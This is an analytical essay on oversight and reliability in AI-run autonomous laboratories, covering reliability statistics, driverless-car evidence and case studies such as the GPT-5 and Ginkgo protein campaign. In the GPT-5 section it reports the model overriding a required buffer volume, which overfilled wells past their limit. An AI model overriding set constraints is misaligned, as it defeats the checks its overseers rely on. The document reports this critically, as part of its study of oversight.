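*Safe-SDL* treats close supervision as temporary, so the attendant could in principle eventually be withdrawn. A system gains autonomy by operating without incidents. After a safety incident, it automatically loses that autonomy until people have found and corrected the cause.

Tobias and Wahab want more lasting human oversight. They say that the people responsible should review and approve all experimental plans and code, that nothing should alter either afterwards, and that a human supervisor should be able to stop any run. Better engineering could resolve one of their reasons, which is that AI is "not yet sufficiently trustworthy" to have charge of safety. Neither better engineering nor a long record of perfect runs would resolve the other, which is that no legal system holds a machine liable for damage, so they want a person to answer for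 each experiment.

An attendant is present while the equipment runs, whereas an approver can read and sign the plan beforehand and then leave. A laboratory could therefore require human approval permanently and still run unattended at night, or it could have someone in the room who has never read the code. Cong says people must lead "throughout the process" but accepts AI agents handling routine execution. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, also favour sustained human oversight over full autonomy, but they present it as the most practical course for the near term.

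People can get used to giving approval. If an agent asks forty times a night and the answer has always been yes, the next request will probably not get much thought. *Safe-SDL* contrasts meaningful oversight with "perfunctory approval of opaque AI decisions", and commends plans that set out their dependencies, resources and risks for the reviewer. Tobias and Wahab suggest visual symbols and short summaries in plain language. Another remedy is to ask less often. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* describes planners that request approval only at decision points fixed in advance, though someone has to choose those points well. Cong's rule could produce many requests unless the protocol already covers ordinary faults such as a clogged tip.

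Keeping an attendant can also leave equipment underused. Ross King, one of the founders of the field, told Tobias and Wahab that seeing empty laboratories as he left work each evening partly motivated him to build a robot scientist. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of LCLS-II, an X-ray laser facility that collects data faster than traditional human-driven experiments can use them. Requiring a person at every decision there would leave much of the facility's capacity unused.

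How much a laboratory loses by delaying unattended operation depends on what limits its work. According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research community's roadmap, scientists can now generate candidate discoveries faster than they can verify them. In laboratories where that is true, running unattended for another night mainly adds to the results waiting to be checked. A laboratory has more reason to hurry if it has an idle quantum computer or a backlog of routine assays.

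### Where the two views part

Supporters of unattended operation and those who want an attendant disagree on four points, one of which is how much trials can prove. Supporters regard hundreds of successes at a fixed task as good grounds for running that task unattended. Critics answer that the successes cover only the conditions somebody thought to try, and may be too few to show reliability even under those conditions.

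Reports of autonomous operation can also leave out human work. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* says that systems in which a model interprets instructions as it goes need frequent human intervention despite claims of autonomy. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* says the current generation of self-driving laboratories needs significant supervision. *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* argues that what matters is whether people's contribution is visible. If nobody records the restarts and repairs, a long campaign shows only what the team and its robot achieved together, which may be far more than the robot could do alone.

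People also disagree about whether these systems need to perform well outside prepared settings. Supporters of unattended operation can argue that they don't, because a laboratory can keep the same racks in the same places. That is realistic for a sealed workcell, but less so for a bench that six students share and rearrange.

Finally, they disagree about whether limits outside the AI can make its errors tolerable. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that checks container volumes, clearances, mixing speeds and chemical compatibility in simulation before any hardware moves, yet calls human judgement essential for interpreting ambiguous results. If such limits stop every dangerous command, a fairly erratic agent wastes only time and materials, which a laboratory can tolerate. But if an agent can do serious harm through a series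 of steps that each pass the checks, its own failure rate and the presence of an attendant still matter.

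## How much reliability a trial can establish

The disagreement over how much trials can prove is partly about arithmetic. Suppose a robot arm loads a centrifuge 100 times without a failure. An arm that fails one load in ten would complete 100 in a row only about three times in 100,000, so the trial nearly rules out a failure rate that high, but it doesn't rule out a rate of one in 200.

### Trials with no failures

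Let p be the chance that the arm fails on any one load. If the loads are independent, the arm completes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p under which a clean record would be less likely than one in twenty. The largest value they can't reject solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

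p ≈ 3/n

If a trial runs n loads without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 loads, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation is close even for short trials. For 20 loads without a failure it gives 15%, and the exact equation gives 14%.

The 95% figure describes how the test performs over many uses. About one in twenty arms that fail on 3% of loads would still complete 100 loads without a fault, so a laboratory that tests many such arms will approve a few of them.

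For faults that can happen at any moment, the calculation uses hours of operation instead of trials. The laser that an AI agent tuned at QuEra held its lock for about 19 hours, which gives an upper bound of 3/19, or about 0.16 drops an hour, nearly four a day. Before tuning, the lock had dropped 1.6 times an hour, and at that rate 19 hours without a drop would have been practically impossible. The soak test is therefore very strong evidence that tuning helped, probably by a factor of ten or more, but it gives little reason to expect the laser to hold for a week.

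The relocking program's record on unprovoked mode hops has the same limitation. It recovered from all 43, but a program that fails about 7% of the time could do the same by chance.

### Trials with some failures

When a trial includes failures, the usual summary is a 95% confidence interval. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as bad would also occur only 2.5% of the time. For the 695 recoveries in 700 formal trials, the interval is about 98.3% to 99.8%. If all five failures occurred in one class of disturbance, the interval for that class would be about 89% to 98%.

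The trials provide less evidence about how reliably the program reports its own failures. It never falsely reported success in 700 trials, so false reports of success probably follow fewer than one disturbance in 230. But only five recoveries failed, and correctly reporting all five is compatible with a program that misses up to 45% of its failures. The program may also have detected and corrected wrong locks partway through successful trials, which would be further evidence, but QuEra gives no count of these.

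A trial can still establish reliability if some runs fail, but it has to be longer. To show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs about 300 runs with no failures, 475 with one or 630 with two. Planning from the start for a longer trial that allows one or two failures is often sensible, because a zero-failure test rejects many good systems. An arm that fails on 0.5% of loads, half the permitted rate, would complete 300 loads without a failure only 22% of the time, but would complete 630 with no more than two failures 39% of the time.

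### Many steps in a row

A high success rate for each step can still mean a poor success rate for the whole workflow. If a protocol has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each fails independently with probability p, the protocol finishes correctly with probability (1 − p)^100. That is about 90% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, but only about 37% if each succeeds 99% of the time.

Longer campaigns require each operation to be much more reliable. AutoDNA's automated campaign ran to 11,382 operations. For an even chance that all of them succeed, each operation can fail at most about 6 times in 100,000. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need to run roughly 49,000 consecutive operations without a failure, more than four times the length of the campaign.

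Nor would one flawless campaign be strong evidence about the next. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what an observer who starts with no other knowledge should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. By the same formula, an observer who knew only about the 19 quiet hours would give the laser a 70% chance of holding through another eight-hour night and about a 10% chance for another week.

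These calculations assume that one failed step spoils everything, but many workflows can detect a failure and repeat the step. Suppose each step fails with probability p, the system detects a fraction d of the failures, and it retries each detected failure once. The chance that a step still ends badly is then

p(1 − d) + p·d·p

The first term covers the failures the system missed and the second covers retries that failed too. With 100 steps and a 1% failure rate per step, the results are:

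| Share of failures detected | Chance that the whole workflow succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% |
| All | 99% |

Detecting 90% of failures therefore helps about as much as making every step ten times more reliable. A second or third retry would add little, because more than 90% of the remaining failures go undetected.

The formula also holds only if a retry is harmless and as likely to succeed as the first attempt. A second attempt through a clogged pipette tip will probably fail too. If the sensor wrongly reported that the first dispense failed, the retry puts a double dose in the well.

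### What the formulas assume

All of these results depend on the trials being independent and on the chance of failure being the same in every trial and in later use. Real equipment departs from these conditions in several ways, most of which make the evidence weaker than it looks.

Shared causes of failure reduce the effective number of trials. Twenty plates of 96 wells contain 1,920 dispenses, which would give a bound of 0.16% if they were independent. But if the robot calibrates itself once per plate, and a bad calibration ruins all 96 wells, the laboratory has effectively run only 20 trials and the bound is 14%. Most equipment falls between these two cases. For groups of m trials whose outcomes have a correlation ρ, statisticians divide the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,920 wells are equivalent to about 183 independent ones, and the bound rises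 to 1.6%.

The five failed recoveries at QuEra had a single cause in the test rig, so they are closer to one event than to five. How often customers would see such failures depends on how often the rig condition recurs, and the interval for 695 successful recoveries out of 700 doesn't measure that.

Wear and drift change the failure rate over time. Running 300 new pumps for ten hours each accumulates 3,000 hours, but would not reveal a seal that wears out after 500 hours. Running a single pump for 3,000 hours would reveal it, but would not show how much pumps vary.

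Testers also choose which faults to try, and in what proportion. QuEra gave each class of disturbance 100 trials, but the classes won't occur equally often in actual use. If all five misses came from one class, and that class made up 80% of disturbances at a customer's site, the overall success rate there would be 96%, not 99.3%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use. They add that nobody could calculate reliability in one environment from reliability measured in another. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) likewise calls for explicit claims of dependability, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

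Leaving out failed trials can make an unreliable system pass. An arm that fails on 1% of loads has about a 5% chance of completing 300 loads without a failure. If a team discards each run that fails and starts over, the arm has a 63% chance of passing within 20 runs. A published result of 300 loads without a failure would then be true but would be weak evidence that the arm is reliable.

Restarting after a repair is easier to defend, but the earlier trials were then run on a different system. A repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Changing the AI model or its instructions also changes the system.

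Repairing faults as they appear does not make up for a short trial. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those left behind are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a command and control system, in which programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

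### Failure rates too low to test

Very low failure rates are impossible to establish by trial because they require too many trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one copy to fail would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

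A target of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Redundancy can get around this problem, but how much it helps depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, according to Butler and Finelli, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

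Testing also can't show whether the versions fail independently. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A team could test that system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure.

An experiment by Knight and Leveson also gives evidence against assuming independence. They had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. One explanation, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is that some inputs are hard, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. An AI agent and a second AI model that checks its plans may also fail together if an unusual reagent is hard for both.

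Few laboratories need failure rates as low as aviation's, but a short trial can't establish some of the rates they need. Suppose a laboratory wants evidence that a workcell will start a fire less than once in 10,000 nights. By the rule of three, it needs 30,000 nights without a fire, which would take one workcell 82 years. A hundred workcells could do it in ten months if they were identical and ran the same work.

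*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends testing software statistically but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is still worthwhile where possible, because a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He thinks it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

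### What large exposure showed for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

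That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years to accumulate. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles would be enough to show that their rates are acceptable.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that driverless cars must be on the road in large numbers before anyone can measure how safe they are. It says that early deployment might improve the cars faster and save more lives overall, or might cause a crash that turns the public against them.

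A decade later, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.01 crashes per million miles involving a serious injury or death, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable roads, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small count, the true average for that distance could be anything from about 0.6 to 9, but even 9 would be far below 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent than for human drivers.

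There is still little evidence about deaths alone. Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Other rare events are just as hard to assess, even over that distance. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 13, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

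*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the broader finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers judged which of the reported incidents a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles according to Smart Cities Dive, against 4.06 for human drivers. This is the source of the 68% reduction that Le Cong cited in support of autonomous laboratories. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo's later Austin data, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer crashes with injuries, though that is a different measure.

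Even a large trial can be run in unrepresentative conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury when they crash. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get little snow and that its comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day.

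Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release through a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that process. The 271.3 million miles presumably cover many versions, so they are better evidence about how Waymo develops software than about its latest version.

Laboratories will find this hard to copy. Waymo has many similar cars doing one task, a law that requires it to report crashes, and a human crash rate for comparison. A workcell may be the only one of its kind, and few laboratories know how often their technicians drop a plate. Laboratories could at least publish the number of attempts along with the failures, so that others can calculate a failure rate. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies don't disclose their mileage.

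### Evidence other than whole-system trials

One way to address these limits is to test the parts separately. Kalra and Paddock contrast a driverless car with an airbag, which is simple enough to test in a laboratory under all the conditions that matter. Laboratory safety devices are often like the airbag. A workcell may need its over-temperature cut-off only once a year, but an engineer can trigger it every minute. Butler and Finelli show that even extreme reliability levels may be testable when a system rarely receives inputs in normal use but testers can exercise it quickly.

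Suppose 300 runs of a workflow pass without overheating, and the cut-off works in all of 3,000 tests, which would take 50 hours at one a minute. The first result bounds overheating at 1% of runs, and the second bounds the cut-off's failures at one in 1,000 demands. If the two are independent, unchecked overheating should happen in fewer than one run in 100,000. Testing the whole system to that level would take 300,000 runs. (Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.)

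The saving depends on the cut-off and the heater's controller failing independently, so it disappears if they share a faulty thermometer. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar objection to calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts. The calculation relies on a model of how the parts interact, and because that model is often taken from the design itself, it tends to omit the designer's mistakes.

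Engineering arguments can also replace some trials. A shelf built for 200 kg doesn't need 3,000 tests with a 20 kg load, because a shelf that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity, so it may handle 999 requests correctly and then fail on an ordinary combination of two settings. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof that a program never commands more than 80 °C doesn't cover a relay that has welded shut and keeps the heater on.

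Evidence from an earlier system is useful when that system was very similar to the new one. A new copy of a well-tested pipetting robot deserves more trust than a new design. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or six in seven after five successful workflows. They also find that claims of extreme reliability depend almost entirely on strong prior beliefs. An engineer who claims a median of a million hours to failure after 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

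In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that expert judgement can't be avoided altogether, but they want experts to state their confidence formally. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a device fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and says nothing about the other 5%. In the worst case, the device always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next use could be about 5%, nearly all of it due to doubt about the expert.

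Many laboratory failures cost so little that a modest bound on the failure rate is enough. If a failure costs L and the laboratory will accept an average loss of c per run, the failure rate must stay below c/L, which takes about 3L/c failure-free runs to show. For a $100 plate and an acceptable loss of $2 a run, 150 failure-free runs are enough. For a fire that would cost $1 million, the same acceptable loss requires 1.5 million failure-free runs, or more than 4,000 years at one a night.

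Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surroundings so that nothing depends on the software being extremely reliable. They cite a guideline for the British nuclear industry that never allows assessors to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. This leads designers to add separate safety mechanisms. A laboratory can do much the same by keeping less solvent in the workcell or splitting an irreplaceable sample into portions.

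The comparison with people also affects how much reliability is enough. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human error is common enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. For a quantum computer running short jobs, even four laser lock drops a day, the highest plausible rate given the soak test, would cause less than a minute of downtime a day at 14 seconds each.

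## Human work and undetected errors in autonomous laboratory campaigns

To calculate a system's reliability, a laboratory needs to know how many runs it attempted, how many failed and whether the system stayed the same throughout. Accounts of long autonomous campaigns rarely include all of this. They report the number of experiments and the scientific result, but leave the human work to the methods and acknowledgements. A scientifically successful campaign can therefore be weak evidence that the system could have run unattended.

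### Who did what in the GPT-5 campaign

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds automated laboratories, had GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. Technicians break bacteria open and collect the fluid from inside, called the lysate, which still contains the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, amino acids and a source of energy. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much each mixture has made.

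GPT-5 chose the reagents for each mixture from a list and decided how much of each to use. It designed whole plates at a time, each with 78 recipes in four copies. After each round it read the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next round. Ginkgo's machines dispensed the liquids, kept the plates at 30 °C and measured the glow.

People wrote all the protocols that drove the machines. Smith and colleagues chose this arrangement so that GPT-5 would explore the biology instead of debugging robot code. Before each design ran, a validation program checked requirements such as reagent availability and permitted volumes. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail this check.

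Smith and colleagues describe the human intervention as primarily preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. In their list of contributions, they credit eight people with loading and unloading the system and doing the manual experiments, eight with preparing lysate and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. They don't report how often those six had to act.

People also changed the experiment between rounds. In the first round, GPT-5 noted in its entries that identical wells gave very different yields, with a standard deviation above 40% of the mean. The average of four such wells is uncertain by about 20%, which is too much to tell a good recipe from a slightly better one. GPT-5 couldn't have fixed this itself. Ginkgo's staff diluted three stock solutions so that the dispenser could transfer them more accurately, reformulated others to keep them from forming solids,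 and tested the new stocks by hand. The median variation within a plate then fell to 17%.

GPT-5 also kept proposing reagents that weren't on its list. The team asked it to rank them and bought those that were commercially available, which ruled out most of the enzymes it had suggested. After the third round, the team switched to a different DNA design and improved its method of preparing lysate. It also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the preprint that described the benchmark recipe. Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round. Because the changes were made together, the effect of GPT-5's new tools can't be separated from that of the better lysate. Any measure of reliability would also have to treat the six rounds as tests of several different systems.

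### Where the 40% saving came from

The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the published benchmark of $698. Smith and colleagues took the benchmark's cost and yield from the publication by Olsen and colleagues, who developed it, rather than from a side-by-side test.

The $422 figure comes from reactions that people mixed by hand in small tubes, the containers Olsen and colleagues had used. The reaction makes more protein in tubes than in the robot's plates, and tubes probably let in more oxygen. The winning recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes and 0.29 in plates. Among the six finalists that Smith and colleagues list, it had the lowest yield in plates and the joint highest in tubes. The automated search had narrowed tens of thousands of recipes to a shortlist, but people picked the winner using manual tests.

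The cost per gram of protein is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams it yields. By that arithmetic, a litre of the winning mixture costs about $1,280, against $1,676 for the benchmark, and yields 27% more protein. Only about $65 of the $390 saved per litre comes from the reagents GPT-5 was choosing. The rest comes from using less lysate and DNA, the amounts of which were the same in every reaction unless Smith and colleagues note otherwise. So people apparently made most of the saving per litre when they set up the standard recipe. GPT-5 probably contributed more to the higher yield, since its mixtures made more protein from less lysate, although the new DNA and better lysate presumably helped too.

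Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) notes that the work had not been peer-reviewed, and all its authors are current or former employees of the two companies. Two of Ginkgo's founders told the station that people still have to provide the right questions and constraints.

### Which plates the totals include

Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 recipes across the six rounds, but their discussion gives campaign totals of over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, which OpenAI publicised. The larger totals must include about 100 plates from outside the six rounds, which Smith and colleagues don't itemise. Both sets of figures average about 62 recipes a plate, so the extra plates look like ordinary screening plates rather than small follow-up tests.

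The smaller total, 29,527 recipes, is also inconsistent with the counts for the individual rounds, which add up to 28,008, about 1,500 fewer. Recipes repeated across rounds can't explain the gap, because counting them more than once would make the sum too large. Accounts of the campaign's length also differ. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives two months for the 36,000 recipes. Smith and colleagues report that the campaign took six months, including two months for the last three rounds.

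None of this changes the cost result, but it matters for calculating a failure rate. If the 100 extra plates had gone wrong, the failure rate would be about one in six. Nothing suggests that they had, but the published totals don't rule it out.

Smith and colleagues report two plates with fundamental design flaws that they discovered only after the machines had run them. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the volume of a required buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells exceeded their 20-microlitre limit. The team then tightened the validation program. In the other, GPT-5's code divided by the wrong number when converting units, so every well received only glucose and ribose from the reagent list.

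Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American a similar story. When GPT-5 got access to new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as possible and set the amount of water to a negative number. In her account, Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume than specified. This is probably the same incident as the overfilled plate, since in both accounts GPT-5 exceeded the volume limit to fit in more reagents. But one account concerns buffer and the other water, and they differ on when people noticed. The error went undetected if nobody noticed until after the run; otherwise, a person reviewed the faulty design and let it through. A record of the campaign's reliability should distinguish the two cases, because a better validation program would help in both, but a more attentive technician would help only if the error had gone undetected.

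Two flawed plates out of 480 is a low rate, but it includes only the flaws that people found. A plate without the building blocks of nucleic acids makes no protein, so people were bound to investigate. If the conversion error had instead halved the amount of one reagent, the plate would have made somewhat less protein, and GPT-5 would probably have attributed the drop to chemistry.

GPT-5 also had little information for spotting such errors at first. For the first three rounds, which used half of the 480 plates, it received only the measured yields. From the fourth round, the team also sent it the liquid-handling errors, the results of control wells and the actual incubation times. Plates due to incubate for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and some sets had 6 hours with shaking. If this happened in the early rounds, GPT-5 could easily have attributed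 the effect of a longer incubation to the recipe. The four copies of each recipe wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because they shared a plate and so had the same incubation.

Ginkgo read the plates before incubation to confirm that they contained lysate, and included known amounts of the purified protein on each plate for calibration. These checks would catch a missed dose of lysate, but probably not the wrong amount of a colourless salt.

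### A message written and read in DNA

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University left more of the decisions to AI. In their system, AutoDNA, a user states a goal in ordinary language and six AI agents divide up the work. Four plan the chemistry by searching the literature, drafting and revising the procedure, and tracking the reagents. The other two write the control code, schedule the instruments and check the results. Pipettes and robot arms move liquids and tubes between instruments.

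The longest demonstration stored a sentence in DNA and read it back. The agents converted a 46-character quotation into 78 short strands, and the machines synthesised, stored and sequenced them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, report that this took 25 instruments, 9,365 steps and 162.9 hours, with no manual intervention apart from replenishing reagents. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, a Japanese account of the work, gives 11,382 operations for the version that *Nature* published on 4 November 2026, so the team either ran the cycle again or changed how it counted. The same account mentions maintenance as well as restocking among the jobs people still do.

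In the preprint, a step is one call to a basic command, such as setting a temperature or starting a heating cycle. The system made about one call a minute, and some calls were much more likely to fail than others. The agents had worked out the synthesis procedure in earlier experiments, and the researchers had saved it in the system's knowledge base. To write the message, the agents retrieved and ran that procedure, so this stage is evidence about a fixed program more than about agents improvising for a week.

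The final check was a good one because the researchers knew what the message should be, and the decoded text matched it. But it could have matched even if a lot had gone wrong during the process. When the team synthesised a test strand of eight DNA letters, each addition worked 97.7% of the time, so only about 83% of the copies were complete. Most of the errors were missing letters, which Wu and colleagues suspect came from clumping of the magnetic beads that hold the strands. The message survived similar errors because a sequencer can compare many copies of each strand, and because one letter in every strand was used for error correction. A correct message therefore doesn't show that all 11,382 operations were faultless, though it would in a workflow where one failed step ruins the result. Anyone who needed pure strands would have to apply a stricter test.

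The preprint describes several errors that the agents handled. When one agent wrote code for a nucleic acid test, it left out the step that puts the reagents into the tubes, then found and corrected the omission. Without the correction, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent also worked out that the tubes had to be capped during heating to prevent evaporation. In a trial with three users, the system tried to use a heater that was already busy, paused, and rewrote the procedure for a thermal cycler that could do the same job.

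These are all faults in code or scheduling, and catching them is useful. But Wu and colleagues report no dropped tubes, blocked tips or abandoned runs, and they don't say how many attempts came before the successful one. The robots may have worked for a week without a physical fault, or the agents or people may have dealt with faults that went unreported.

The nucleic acid test, at least, was compared directly with manual work. On eight samples, AutoDNA's readings were statistically equivalent to manual ones, and both methods identified the same samples as positive. This is better evidence than a step count that AutoDNA carried out the test properly, though eight samples are few.

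### Faults that stop a run

The A-Lab makes new inorganic materials and belongs to the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots grind and mix powders, bake them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the measurements and proposes the next experiments, while people set the direction of the research and refine the machines. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out overnight, the work halts and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert. The student can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

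A halt like this is inconvenient but easy to count, because it leaves a timestamped message. The laboratory can also record whether the student resolved it remotely or had to come in. A month of such messages would be better evidence about the A-Lab's readiness for unattended work than the number of materials it made.

Retellings of a campaign can also leave out human interventions. Tetsuwan Scientific, another partner in Anthropic's hardware preview, ran a campaign to predict how precisely a pipetting robot dispenses. During the campaign, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent. Anthropic's announcement describes the agent finding a centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. As elmerdata.ai points out, Tetsuwan's report adds that the system sealed the plate and messaged an operator to carry it to the centrifuge, then messaged again to have it carried back. Both accounts are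 true, but the plate could not have reached the centrifuge without someone there to carry it.

In a trial at Genentech, people helped without touching anything. Anthropic describes the trial as a proof of concept for automating a standard measurement of protein concentration with a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find the pipetting speed that best matched an expert's transfer. It settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts confirmed that these speeds were reasonable, noze reports. Claude also recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a tip or had trouble detecting liquid.

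Claude could not recover from errors caused by bubbles. It retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the solution and made more bubbles. Bubbles also change the volume the pipette draws up and distort the final optical reading, so a retry that seemed to work could still have produced a wrong concentration.

R&D World reports that human experts had to intervene by telling Claude that the fault was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run. A log of only physical repairs would omit this intervention, even though Claude needed the advice to continue. Claude may need the same advice again if the next run starts without a record of the conversation.

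Human involvement doesn't always help. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for a robotic workstation. Its AI agents calculate the quantities, assign the vials and set the heating, stirring and timing. A person reviews the instructions before the robot starts. The developers tried it on five experiments of increasing difficulty. According to R&D World, the final version's instructions loaded onto the machine every time for the first four experiments and with occasional problems for the fifth. The robot fully carried out two of the five. Successful loading shows that the instructions are in the right form, but not that the experiment will work.

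An expert systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs got much better results than the automated system alone, but still missed some errors, including an omitted stirring speed, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, its instructions were less accurate than those it produced without their answers. AutoLabs also checks its own work by giving a language model the protocol and a list of things to verify. Checks without such a list were better at finding wrong chemical amounts, but they sometimes added redundant steps, such as extra water. A laboratory that says a person approved every protocol should therefore say which kinds of error that person has shown they can find.

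### Faults that leave a believable result

Tetsuwan's campaign also had a problem that no alarm could have caught. The robot made 9,143 dispenses under 1,508 conditions because the company wanted to know how precision depended on the type of transfer. When the company analysed the data, it found that roughly a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates rather than from pipetting.

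The 36 edge wells on a 96-well plate lose water faster than the wells in the middle. If a robot always makes one type of transfer into the edge wells, the effect of evaporation looks like an effect of that transfer, even if every machine is working correctly. Repeating the experiment in the same layout makes the wrong result more precise but doesn't correct it, because the same wells dry out again.

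Tetsuwan randomised the order of the dispenses, which keeps a position effect from consistently favouring one condition. It also filled the wells to a constant volume beforehand, subtracted background readings and left out wells with bubbles. The effect of evaporation is well understood, but its size still surprised the company. The company says most of the project's effort went into designing the experimental loop rather than into the model the loop was meant to improve.

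Tetsuwan and Anthropic summarize the result differently, and the discrepancy is unresolved. Tetsuwan reports that its refined model predicted precision better than the manufacturer's datasheet in 33 of 45 test sessions, with a p-value of about 0.003. Anthropic reports 31 of 45 and a p-value of 0.001. Fewer wins should give a larger p-value, and elmerdata.ai calculates that 31 wins would give 0.016 on the usual two-sided test. Both companies report the same main finding, that the model predicted about 12% better, but the discrepancy gives readers reason to want the underlying records.

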